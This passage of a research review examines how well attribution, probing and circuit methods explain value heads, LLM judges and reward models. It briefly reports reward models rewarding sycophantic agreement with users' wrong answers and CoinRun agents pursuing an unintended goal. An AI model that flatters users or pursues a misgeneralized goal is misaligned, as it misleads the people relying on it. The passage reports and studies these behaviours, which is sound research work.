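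Explaining the policy isn't enough to explain performance. In one gridworld state, the horizontal coordinate contributed more than the vertical one to the probability of the best action. But the two contributed equally to the return, because the horizontal coordinate also raised the probability of the worst action.

The examples prove that a value attribution can't be relied on to explain an agent's behaviour or performance. This needs no further experiment, since it follows from the definitions. But Beechey and colleagues go too far in their first paper when they conclude that value attributions have no relation to either. When the Mastermind agent has enough clues to identify the code, the same features get high attributions for value, behaviour and performance.

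It is unclear how well the method would work on an Atari network, because the researchers calculated exact Shapley values for games with few features, the largest being a 16-square Minesweeper. Averaging over matching states also gives a feature credit for the information it carries, even if the network doesn't use it. For example, the road sign's distance would get half the credit even if the car's program read only the arrow. Beechey and colleagues discuss replacing hidden features independently instead, which gives unused features no credit but can feed the network states that never occur.

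### Coins and walls in CoinRun

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed study of a value head. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent runs to the right, past saws and enemies, to reach a coin at the end of the level. One network produces both the value estimate and nine action logits. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin, so the value estimate is roughly the probability of finishing the level.

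The researchers applied integrated gradients to the network's third convolutional layer, with all activations set to zero as the baseline. The attributions add up to the value estimate minus the baseline's estimate, and they corresponded to recognisable objects. Coins usually had positive attributions, while saws and enemies usually had negative ones.

The maps also explained some of the value head's mistakes. In one frame, the estimate rose from 95 to 98 percent because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another, it fell from 94 to 85 percent because the network mistook the agent, crouching against a mottled background, for a saw. Neither mistake lasted long enough to change what the agent did, so a value map can explain a wrong estimate well without explaining anything about behaviour.

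To test their interpretation of the features, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights so that later layers no longer received the saw feature. The share of levels the agent failed because of saws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, and other failures hardly changed. When they removed the feature for enemies moving left, failures caused by those enemies rose from 0.16 to 4.69 percent. The researchers had found both features through the value estimate, but the failures came from the policy, so the two outputs must share these features. When the researchers instead made the saws invisible and left the network unedited, the agent failed 32 percent of levels because of saws, so the network must also have other ways of detecting them.

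Some attributions had the wrong sign. The saw feature sometimes had positive attribution in one place and negative attribution right next to it. Hilton and colleagues suspect that this happens because some objects nearly always appear together. If a coin and a long wall both mark the end of a level, and seeing the end should raise the estimate by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 point for each. It could also add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both solutions give the same estimate on ordinary levels, where the coin and wall appear together, but their attribution maps would look quite different.

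In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) separated the coin from the wall by training agents on ordinary CoinRun and then putting the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but ran past the coin to the end of the level. The network that Hilton and colleagues released behaves the same way.

The researchers then examined the two outputs separately. They compared the average value estimate on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin, and concluded that the value head favoured the wall at the end over the coin. The policy had instead learned to move right, so neither output had learned the intended goal.

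This is the best evidence from a real network that an explanation of one output can mislead about the other. Someone who saw only the value attributions on ordinary levels might expect the agent to look for coins, while tests of the value head on altered levels would suggest that it looks for walls. Neither prediction describes the policy. The policy isn't necessarily easier to explain, because "move right" and "move to the wall" lead to the same actions on ordinary levels, and an attribution map for the policy would also have to distinguish them there.

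### What a fair comparison would need

Recent work has studied policy and value outputs but hasn't compared how well attribution explains them. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that when the policy and value head have separate networks, those networks learn to extract different information. The policy benefits from information that stays the same across levels. Comparing attributions between separate networks would therefore mix differences between the kinds of output with differences in what the networks learned.

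Value maps are easy to confuse with policy maps. A value map doesn't show which pixels matter most for an agent's decision, but *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes saliency maps in those terms. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a value function's gradients to choose which pixels an agent's network should focus on, and masks the rest. In the toy game, this could keep the chest and mask the ladder.

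Some of the methods needed for a better test already exist. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up saliency over whole objects instead of judging heatmaps by eye. They use the same images throughout training, compare agents under controlled conditions, and check important results against other saliency methods and the agents' behaviour. Across agents trained with four algorithms, they found characteristic differences in which objects mattered. But DQN and QR-DQN choose actions by their estimated values, whereas A2C and PPO train a separate policy, so some of the differences could come from explaining different kinds of output.

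The results so far support the toy reward model's suggestion that an attribution can be accurate for a scorer's raw score and still give the wrong explanation of a choice. But none of the studies shows that attribution is less faithful to a scorer than to a decision-maker, because none checked both outputs of a network against the same standard.

A suitable experiment would use a network whose two outputs share layers, and a game containing objects with known effects. A chest that is worth the same whichever way the agent goes should affect only the value. An arrow pointing to whichever of two doors hides a prize should affect only the choice. If the experimenter turns the arrow round and moves the prize, the best action changes but the value doesn't. Other objects should affect both outputs or neither. The experimenter would change these objects in the game, as Atrey and colleagues did,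 and measure how each output responds. An attribution method would pass the test if, for each output, it ranked the objects in the order of their measured effects, which avoids comparing points with logits.

The two outputs should also face the same question. For the policy, that could be the difference between the logits for left and right. For the value head, which has no built-in alternative, a simulator can supply the screens that would follow each action. Adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state gives

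[r_left + γV(s_left)] − [r_right + γV(s_right)],

which is an estimate of Q(left) − Q(right). The chest cancels, as it does in the policy. The experimenter could then explain this difference as well as the raw value, using the same masks and several attribution methods, for many agents and games. If attributions for the raw value predicted its measured changes as well as those for the policy did, the misleading value maps would be a result of asking the wrong question. If they did worse for both the raw value and the difference, that would be evidence that the value head itself is harder to explain.

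## What probes find in scorers and in models that choose

Input attribution can show that an output depends on a word or a treasure chest, but not what the network has computed about it. Probes can help show this. If a probe trained to recognise good answers does better than the network's own score, the activations contain useful information that the score doesn't reflect. This doesn't necessarily mean that the network has already computed which answer is better and left that result out of its score.

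### Judges whose activations beat their verdicts

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026), the largest test of this idea, evaluates 50 judges on adversarial pairs from the LLMBar benchmark. In these pairs, the worse answer looks better, for example because it is longer or more polished. The study shows every pair in both orders and averages the results to cancel any preference for the first or second position. The judges agreed with the human labels on 45.6 percent of pairs, which is worse than guessing, although the median judge reached 89 percent on an easier set.

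For each judge, the researchers then trained a small logistic-regression probe on the judge's activations from just before its verdict. They left the judge unchanged and tested the probe on pairs not used to train it.

| Method | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, both orders averaged | 45.6% |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 79.9% |
| Probe | 84.6% |
| Probe, surface features removed | 68.6% |
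| Probe, surface features removed and labels shuffled | 50.7% |

Since the shorter answer is usually right on these pairs, a probe could do well just by learning to prefer it. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed whatever a regression could predict from nine surface features, including length, position and formatting. The probe still reached 68.6 percent, and 68.4 percent on a subset with balanced lengths, where the averaged verdict reached 48.2 percent. So the activations contain information about the labels that doesn't come from length.

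Any probe trained on shuffled labels will score about 50 percent on new pairs, so this control mainly shows that no answers leaked from the training pairs into the test pairs. It can't show whether the probe recovered an assessment the judge had already made or built a new one from other information about the text in the activations.

Mukherjee and Sitaram are careful about this, and keep three claims apart:

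- **Decodable:** a probe can predict the human label from the activations.
- **Causally influential:** changing the activations changes the verdict.
- **Used:** the judge formed its verdict from the information that the probe found.

Their probes establish the first claim and their patching experiments establish the second, but they don't claim to have shown the third. Patching a whole layer replaces everything in it, including whatever the probe reads, so it can't show which part changed the verdict.

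### Where the advantage disappears

The probe's advantage varied greatly between benchmarks. To predict it, the researchers measured how well length alone predicts the human labels on each one.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Averaged verdict | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy pairs | 77% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
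| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

Probes gained more over the unaveraged verdict on benchmarks where length better predicted the labels, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the eight benchmarks. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest reading a judge's activations only where length alone is right at least 75 percent of the time. This rule is useful, but the gains may simply arise because a probe trained on a benchmark's labels can learn how length relates to quality on that benchmark, information the judge doesn't have.

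Transfer tests suggest the same conclusion. A probe that had found the judge's own assessment of which answer is better should also work on other benchmarks. Probes trained on other data beat the judge's verdict on only one of the eight benchmarks, although another version, pooled over several datasets, gained 3 percentage points on data it had not seen.

The researchers expected probes to have no advantage over a judge's own scores when the judge scores one answer at a time against a rubric, because there is no second answer whose length or position could sway it. On two sets of human-scored answers in Indian languages, the probes did no better than the judges' scores. But both the judges' scores (−0.01 on one set and 0.01 on the other) and the probes' predictions (0.02 and −0.05) had almost no correlation with the human scores. The probes also had little training data, with only 80 human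 scores per set. Because neither method predicted the human scores, we can't tell whether the rubric format removed the probes' advantage.

### A bad assessment or a badly reported one?

In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) did find an advantage when judges score one text at a time. They ask whether a judge that disagrees with people failed to form an assessment or formed one but didn't report it.

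Two judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rated 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to split the activations just before the rating into features. For each criterion, they kept the few dozen features that were active unusually often on summaries experts had rated high or on summaries experts had rated low. They then trained a probe on these features to predict the experts' median rating and tested it on 320 other summaries. The table gives agreement with the experts as Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement.

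| Criterion | Gemma: score | Gemma: probe | Qwen: score | Qwen: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probe did better in seven of the eight cases, though the two differences for relevance are small enough to be chance.

Part of the gap could come from the level of the scores. If experts give nearly every summary a 5 and a judge gives nearly every one a 3, α is negative even if the judge puts the summaries in the right order. A probe trained on expert ratings corrects the level. Haldar and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict the expert ratings from the judge's output alone. This improved the agreement but still fell short of the probe on activations, so the judges' different use of the scale doesn't fully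 explain the gap. Few probing studies include this control, but it should be standard, because without it only the probe is trained on human labels.

The large gap for fluency may have another cause. The judges' rubric asked for text without formatting problems, but the summaries in this dataset are all in lower case. The experts evidently didn't mind. Crowd workers who rated the same summaries also disagreed systematically with the experts (α = −0.39). So the judges may have applied the rubric reasonably and reported their assessment accurately, while the probe could have learned from the expert labels to ignore the lower-case text. Neither half of the researchers' question describes this possibility well.

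The features seem to depend on the criterion. When the researchers selected features twice for the same criterion, using different halves of the training data, the two sets overlapped by 86 percent in Gemma and 83 percent in Qwen. Sets for different criteria overlapped by only 62 percent in Gemma and 40 percent in Qwen. But existing descriptions of Gemma's selected features mention numbers and code, not summaries. A probe built on them can predict an expert's rating without giving a reason a person could check. Haldar and colleagues also say their evidence is correlational and doesn't show that a judge uses these features when it produces a score.

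### Probing reward models

Reward models show a similar gap. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that reward estimates read from a middle layer had a rank correlation with human labels 0.2 to 0.3 higher than the scalar head's output did. In their example, the correlation was about 0.06 at the head and 0.36 at the best layer.

The low figure for the head is surprising, since the reward models tested include ArmoRM and a Skywork model, which do well on standard tests. If the correlation pools answers to different prompts, the free quantity C(x) could be part of the reason. Choosing the best of several dozen layers also favours the middle layers unless the choice uses separate data.

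In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) built MRMBench, a benchmark that tests what reward models encode about six qualities. They freeze a reward model, take the final internal state that its head would use as input, and train a linear classifier on it to predict a label such as "harmful" or "harmless". They conclude that reward models capture human preferences well, but none does best on every quality.

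The accuracies look high, but some labels are much more common than others. The extended version, *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), lists 12,016 "basic" and 1,859 "expert" training examples for complexity, so always answering "basic" would be right 87 percent of the time on those data. In the main results, five of the 16 models get exactly 90.9 percent on complexity and none gets more than 91.1. It helps to compare the model with the highest average, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, with one of the weaker ones:

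| Quality | GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 90.9% | 54.5% |
| Helpfulness | 71.1% | 71.7% |
| Correctness | 72.6% | 74.5% |
| Coherence | 69.9% | 72.5% |
| Complexity | 91.1% | 90.9% |
| Verbosity | 82.2% | 82.2% |

The much larger UltraRM-13B has the same six figures as RM-Gemma-2B to within 0.1 points, though in a different order, as if somebody had moved one of them to the wrong column. This would be a remarkable coincidence unless the classifiers for both models gave the most common label nearly every time. If they did, the right-hand column shows what a probe can score without reading anything from the activations. The evidence that the first model encodes harmlessness is then strong, but its other five accuracies show very little. (Its probes may still have read something about helpfulness, for example, because a classifier trained on a more balanced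 mix can do worse than constant guessing on an unbalanced test.)

Wang and colleagues also trained ten reward models on different amounts of preference data and used each one to train a chatbot. For every quality, accuracy on the harder version of MRMBench had a correlation above 0.8 with the chatbot's win rate against the starting model, which estimates how often people or other models would prefer the chatbot. The benchmark is therefore useful for choosing a reward model, but the correlation doesn't show that the probed information caused the improvement, because more preference data could improve both the probe results and the chatbot.

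They then use the benchmark to ask which qualities a reward model relies on for a particular answer. They group labelled examples by quality, find the centre c of each group's internal states, and calculate

d = ‖h − c‖,

where h is the state for the new answer. A small distance is supposed to mean that the reward relies on that quality. But the head's direction w_r doesn't appear in the formula. Two reward models with the same internal states and opposite heads would get identical explanations, although one would reward exactly what the other penalises. The distance shows which examples an answer resembles, and a question about making a pipe bomb naturally resembles the examples about harm.

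These distances can still be useful. When the researchers left out training answers far from every centre, the resulting chatbot won 62.5 percent of comparisons with the starting model, compared with about 57 percent after ordinary training and 54.3 percent when they left out the same number at random. Reward models probably make more mistakes on unfamiliar answers, and measuring distance can identify those answers without explaining their scores.

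### Removing what a probe finds

Changing the activations along a probe's direction and measuring the effect on the score is a stronger test. *One Bias After Another* does this for several biases. For length, the researchers collect a long and a short correct answer to each of many mathematics questions. The probe's direction p points from the average internal state of the short answers to that of the long ones, scaled to length 1. They then remove everything along this direction:

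h′ = h − (p·h)p.

With a linear head w_r, the new score is w_r·h′ = (w_r − (w_r·p)p)·h, up to the constant b_r. Removing a direction from the final state is therefore the same as removing it from the head. If w_r·p is 0, the score doesn't depend on the probe's direction p, however well that direction separates the examples. At the last layer of a reward model, computing w_r·p is therefore enough to tell whether a decodable direction is also used.

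The method has to work on the examples used to find p, because subtracting everything along p removes the whole difference between the two group averages and gives both groups the same average score. The informative results come from other data. The researchers generated 64 answers to each of 512 new prompts and measured the correlation between reward and length within each prompt. The average size of this correlation across five reward models fell from 0.10 to 0.04 after the subtraction. Removing the directions for length, position and uncertainty together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

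The oldest of the five models scored long answers higher, while several newer ones penalised length so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five penalised expressions of doubt. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered accuracy by 22.6 percent on average, and removing the uncertainty direction reduced this penalty in every model. The method also reduced differences between answer positions for three models.

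The method could not reduce sycophancy without side effects. The researchers selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the user's wrong answer 24 to 63 percent of the time. Removing the direction for agreement with the user had side effects because, for example, it also reduced agreement with users who were right. This makes sense because the intervention removes the reward for agreement whether or not the user is correct, while an unbiased scorer should reward agreement only when the user is right. The researchers grouped sycophancy with a bias towards the writing styles of particular language models, which was weak on average but affected all five reward models.

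*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the head instead of the activations. The method learns a direction for each of several attributes, chooses how far to move the head, and selects the edits that seem most relevant to a new dataset. Across five reward models, this raised average accuracy on a difficult benchmark from 52.5 to 60.8 percent. The paper also reports that chatbots trained with an edited reward model were less sycophantic. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because a chatbot can agree less often with users who are wrong by agreeing less with everyone.

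### Good reasoning or a finished answer?

A probe or feature can separate high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones and still have the wrong label. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning. They ran them through an ordinary Llama language model and trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations. A selected subset of the features separated the two groups almost perfectly, but it could still be wrong to label them as features for good reasoning.

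They then checked what the solutions in each group had in common. In the high-reward group, 99 percent had a boxed final answer, compared with 69 percent in the other group. All the high-reward solutions had a complete reasoning section, compared with 83 percent of the others. A classifier that used only these two features and solution length reached an AUC of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance, though this varied a lot between test splits. A classifier that counted words and short phrases reached 0.83. A standard autoencoder, trained on general text, did not separate the groups at all, so Nagilla and colleagues conclude that their own autoencoder had mostly fitted the difference between complete and incomplete solutions in its training data.

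Completeness is a confound in a search for features of sound reasoning, so its effect should be subtracted. But an explanation of why the solutions received their rewards should keep it, because a solution with no final answer may have scored badly for that reason. The same applies to length in the judge experiments. Removing its effect shows that the activations contain other information about quality, but an explanation of a verdict has to include length if the judge used it.

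### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

The same difficulty arises in probing studies of game-playing agents. One of the best known examines AlphaZero, whose network has both kinds of output. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games. Twenty shared blocks of layers feed a policy head and a value head, and the value head predicts the result of the game.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in the shared blocks. They defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player has both bishops, while others were Stockfish 8's scores for things like king safety. For each concept, block and stage of training, they trained a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on other positions.

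Each block has 16,384 activations, so a probe can easily fit meaningless patterns. To limit this, the researchers used a penalty that made each probe rely on only a few activations. They also trained probes on random targets, and on the raw board position instead of the activations. The raw-position comparison matters because a network can make the information in its input easier to read but can't add to it. If a simple probe predicts a concept just as well from the board as from the activations, the network need not have computed that concept.

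Many concepts passed this test. From the tenth block onwards, the probes explained more than 75 percent of the variation in Stockfish's overall evaluation. They also predicted whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, more accurately in later blocks. Other concepts, including Stockfish's overall rating of threats, were easiest to read in early blocks. The network may use these in intermediate steps and then either discard them or store them in a form that a linear probe can't read. *Probing Preference Representations* found the final layer best for reward models, but it tested only four layers in each of two models.

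To find out how the concepts relate to the value head, McGrath and colleagues predicted its output v from the concepts themselves:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b),

where each c is the value of a concept in the position and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. When they used only differences in the number of each piece, the weights approached the values that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth more than a rook and a rook more than a bishop. With broader concepts, material mattered first, after about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility became important from about 32,000 steps, when many of them also became readable inside the network.

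The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik described a similar progression before he saw these results. He compared games between versions from different stages of training and thought the version at 32,000 steps understood material better than the one at 16,000, and that the next improvement was in king safety. This makes it more plausible that the regression found something about how AlphaZero evaluates positions. But the regression doesn't use the network's activations, so it can't show that the value head uses the directions the probes found. McGrath and colleagues say a probe might have found something that only correlates with a concept.

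We also can't tell from the study whether probes explain values better than choices. Both heads read the shared blocks, so a concept found there might affect one head, both or neither. The researchers related concepts to the value head's output but didn't do the same for the policy's move probabilities. In the earlier toy game, a probe could find both the treasure chest and the ladder in the shared layers, although only the ladder affects the choice.

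An intervention could show which head uses a chess concept, but it is hard to change one concept without changing others. For example, if a queen is shielding her king from check, moving her to a square where she can't be captured also puts the king in check. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem but may create a state that no real position would produce. Later work on AlphaZero, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), tested newly discovered concepts by checking that another AI agent could learn them, then used puzzles to teach them to four grandmasters. This shows that a concept carries usable information about chess, but not which head uses it.

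### Does the probe explain the scorer or replace it?

An explanation of a scorer should account for its mistakes. On adversarial LLMBar, the probes were right on 84.6 percent of pairs and the judges on 45.6 percent. Since each pair has only two possible answers, a probe and its judge must have disagreed on at least 39 percent of pairs on average. This minimum rises if the probe becomes more accurate while the judge's accuracy stays the same. A probe that predicted the human labels perfectly would mispredict the judge's verdict on every pair the judge got wrong.

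In the toy reward model, suppose annotators care only about correctness. A probe trained on their labels would learn to read correctness from the activations and ignore length, so it would rank A first and give B and C the same score. The reward model ranks B above C only because B is longer, and the probe would miss this. To find it, we would have to train the probe on the model's own scores or margins, or look at the weights in its head.

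Probes can work well as replacements for a judge. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared a probe with only 41 adjustable numbers to a judge with about 24 billion parameters. After training on 3,349 human labels, the probe was right on 75.3 percent of test pairs, while the original judge was right on 70.0 percent. A version of the judge that they fine-tuned on the same labels, without searching for the best settings, was right on 65.9 percent. In another test with fewer labels, however, a lighter form of fine-tuning beat the probes. A small chatbot trained on a probe's labels for LLMBar also learned human preferences much better than one trained on the judge's verdicts. These results are good reasons to use a probe, but they don't show that the judge itself uses the information the probe reads.

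ArmoRM's labelled heads are probes that do both jobs, because the model calculates its score from their outputs. For other scorers, a probe trained on human labels mainly rules out the explanation that the scorer made an error because its activations contained no easily readable information about the right answer. It doesn't show why the scorer gave that information too little weight. Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the direction for length from the judges' activations. The bias towards long answers disappeared, but agreement with people didn't improve, so the bias was not simply distorting otherwise good verdicts.

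These limits apply equally to decision-makers. At the last layer, we can compare a probe's direction with w_r in a reward model, or with the difference between the readout rows for "A" and "B" in a judge. At earlier layers of either network, we have to intervene and measure what changes.

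## Whether circuit methods fail more on scorers

Direct attribution is a fast way to look for the components that matter. For one pair of responses, Nadaf's library calculates every sublayer's contribution in about 10 seconds, but takes about 30 minutes to patch all 64 sublayers one at a time. If the contributions predicted the patching effects, researchers could skip most of the patching. Two studies from 2026 tested this on reward models and got different results.

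### Two tests of direct attribution

Nadaf took one pair of responses on each of three topics. For each pair, Nadaf ranked the sublayers by the size of their contributions, then ranked them again by how much replacing their activations with those from the rejected response changed the score. The table gives the rank correlation between the two.

| Pair about | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
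| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLP sublayers contributed most by direct attribution, with 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points, but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP sublayer changed the score by 30.3 points. Nadaf concludes that direct attribution doesn't predict causal importance in reward models, and suggests that the two measures disagree more than in language models, perhaps because a single-number output makes it easier for redundant pathways to compensate for each other.

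Mukherjee and Sitaram ran a similar test on 41 judges, comparing each component's direct contribution with the effect of knocking it out. The rank correlation was 0.31, and it was below 0.5 for 95 percent of the judges. For scalar reward models it was 0.32. By this test, direct attribution predicts the effect of knocking out a component about equally poorly in both kinds of network.

An earlier version of the reward-model test gave a correlation of about 0.97, but a check with random components showed that this was an artefact. Estimating knockout effects from stored activations, without rerunning the later layers, can produce such a figure. The estimate then contains only direct effects, so it agrees with direct attribution whatever the network does.

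Mukherjee and Sitaram's result deserves more weight than Nadaf's. Nadaf used only three pairs per model, too few to establish that the typical correlation is negative. His significance tests don't fix this, because they treat the 64 sublayers of one run as independent observations. He acknowledges that the results are about specific examples. He also didn't run the test on a language model, so he measured no difference that the single-number output could explain. Mukherjee and Sitaram's evidence is limited too, since they intervened on only five reward models and give a confidence interval for the judges but not for the reward models.

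### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose we patch component c at the last token, replacing its output for response A with its output for response B. If we hold the final normalisation fixed, the score falls by

w_r·(c_A − c_B) + Σ w_r·(d_A − d_A′),

where the sum runs over all later components, d_A is a later component's normal output for A, and d_A′ is its output after the patch. The first term is the direct effect, which is what direct attribution measures when it is applied to the margin. The sum is the indirect effect.

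In the toy reward model, an early component might check whether the answer is correct and write the result in a direction that the head ignores. The last component could then read this result and add 2 points. If we compare A with an incorrect version of A, direct attribution gives the early component 0 points and the last component 2 points. Patching gives each component 2 points, because the score depends on both.

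Mukherjee and Sitaram found that 82 percent of the effect behind the judges' biases was indirect. Direct contributions peaked at layer 30, while knockouts had the largest effect at layer 18. This explains the low correlation without invoking redundancy. A component can be essential and still have almost no direct effect, because its influence reaches the output through other components.

In the same judges, removing the attention heads with the most influence on position bias reduced the bias by 33 to 54 percent, compared with about 3 percent for random heads. Removing heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51 percent on others. So the judges' computations are concentrated enough for interventions to locate, although direct attribution often identifies the wrong components.

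A single-number output can't by itself make direct attribution less reliable. A judge that answers "good" or "bad" has a logit difference of w·h, where h is its final internal state and w is the readout row for "good" minus the row for "bad". A reward model with the same layers and w as its head would give the same number as its score, so every attribution and patching effect would also be the same. If attribution does work worse on reward models, the cause must be what training does to the layers or the pairs that researchers use to test the models.

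### Why the last layer seemed not to matter

Nadaf explains the weak effect of the late MLP sublayers by saying that parallel paths compensate when one sublayer changes. This can't be true of the last MLP sublayer, because only the normalisation and the head come after it. If that sublayer contributes 5.6 points to the margin, replacing its output at the last token with its output for the rejected response must lower the score by about 5.6 points, apart from the effect of normalisation.

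The patch may never have reached the last token. As described earlier, this happens whenever the preferred response is the longer one. In that case, patching the last MLP sublayer can't change the score, and patching the two MLP sublayers before it could affect the score only through the few remaining attention sublayers.

Another possibility is that the 5.6 points belong to the preferred response's raw score. Nadaf describes the margin as the attribution target but doesn't state whether the correlations used the margin or the raw score. If the last MLP sublayer adds 5.6 points to both responses, it contributes nothing to the margin, and swapping its outputs has no effect. The disagreement would then be another case like the 5 points for code.

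The large effects in early layers also have a simple explanation. The first MLP sublayer has seen little context, so its output depends mostly on the individual words. Replacing it along the whole text gives the network the embeddings of one response and much of the early processing of another. This is close to swapping the text, but the result is a mixture that no real text would produce. A complete swap would change the score by exactly the margin, which averaged 6.4 points for Skywork's helpfulness pairs. A change of 30.3 points is almost five times as large. Unless the margin of this pair was unusual, the patch must have damaged the run as well as removing the preference. (Nadaf's library includes a tool that flags patched activations far from normal ones, which would be a good way to check.)

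Results for the last layer differ when the texts are better matched. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) traced two judges that rate summaries from 1 to 5, Themis (built on Llama 3) and Prometheus (built on Mistral). They had GPT-4o insert one error into each summary, such as a misspelling or a wrong name, and record which tokens changed. They then copied activations from the run on the clean summary into the run on the flawed one and measured how much of the original rating behaviour returned.

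At the changed word, the MLP sublayers of the first few layers had the largest effects, which is expected if patching them partly restores the original word. At the last token, attention in layers 13 to 15 of 32 brought in information about the error, and later MLP sublayers turned it into a rating. The last MLP sublayer had the largest effect of all in Themis, but in Prometheus its effect was strongly negative, counteracting the rating that earlier layers had prepared.

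Vasava and Jiang ran the same experiment on base Llama 3, which lacks the training that produced Themis. Attention carried the information to the last token in much the same layers, and the later MLP sublayers had effects of about the same size. Training as a judge mainly reduced the early MLP sublayers' effects at the last token, from 0.056 to 0.010, and made the rating readable at layer 26 instead of 28. So most of the route from error to rating already existed before that training. The study leaves out summaries whose rating didn't change, so it doesn't show what happens when a judge misses an error.

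### Where a preference becomes visible

A lens can also show a preference at a different depth from where the network determines it. Mukherjee and Sitaram patched in the last token's internal state from a run with the two answers swapped. In the median judge, this first changed the verdict 58 percent of the way through the network, while a lens first showed the verdict at 91 percent. Patching worked at an earlier layer than the lens in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements.

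In Skywork, Nadaf's reward lens showed half the preference at about 90 percent of the network's depth, close to the judges' 91 percent. Skywork may settle its preference that late, even though the judges settled theirs much earlier than the lens suggested in other tests. When judges rated a single answer, as reward models do, patching changed the rating only at 90 to 100 percent of the depth. Patching Skywork's last-token state layer by layer, with pairs that differ in one respect, would test this.

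These depths are approximate. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested ten depths in each judge, using between 8 and 12 items.

### An evaluator inside the judge

Unlike a reward model, a judge has to turn its evaluation into a token. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the evaluation from its conversion into a token. In their opening example, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters reads two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. It rates their similarity at 3 out of 5, but answers "No" when asked whether they are similar.

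They traced circuits in five language models on five tasks: grammar, logical entailment, sentence similarity, restaurant reviews and preferences between chatbot responses. Each test used two prompts of equal length that deserved different ratings. They sought to explain the expected rating, an average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, which turns a choice among five tokens into a single score.

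The method, edge attribution, estimates the importance of a connection from a sending component S to a receiving component R as

(S_clean − S_corrupt)·∇R,

where ∇R is the gradient of the expected rating with respect to R's input. The gradient passes through all the layers after R, so the estimate includes indirect effects, which direct attribution leaves out. It is still only a linear approximation, and Feldhus and colleagues therefore tested it by intervention. They started from the run on the corrupted prompt, restored the highest-ranked connections to their clean values, and measured how much of the difference in expected rating came back.

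In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference, while restoring random connections recovered almost none. For the grammar task in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, there were about 1.46 million connections to choose from. This test checks only whether the top-ranked connections are sufficient, unlike a rank correlation over all components. But it shows that attribution can find a small causal circuit for a single-number target, provided the method accounts for indirect effects.

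The method failed on the same Gemma model for reviews and chatbot preferences, where 200 connections recovered almost nothing. On Llama 3.1, recovery was slow for entailment and only partial for reviews.

To find what different output formats share, the researchers traced a second circuit for each task, with the model answering in categories such as "Yes" and "No" instead of giving a rating. They call the overlap between the two circuits the latent evaluator, and they call the parts that belong to only one format the task formatters. Of the 17 attention heads they analysed in Gemma's grammar circuits, 3 belonged to both formats, 9 only to ratings and 5 only to categories. The shared parts were mostly in the middle and late layers, and the formatters were typically late attention heads.

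Two circuits that read the same sentences would overlap even if the shared part did nothing but read. The researchers therefore set the outputs of the shared components to zero. The models' ratings collapsed. They then tested whether the models could still answer factual questions, and compared the damage with that from removing equally many random components. These are the results for multiple-choice questions on clinical knowledge:

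| Model | Intact | Shared components removed | Random components removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 48% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 47% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79% | 18% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88% | 85% | 63% |
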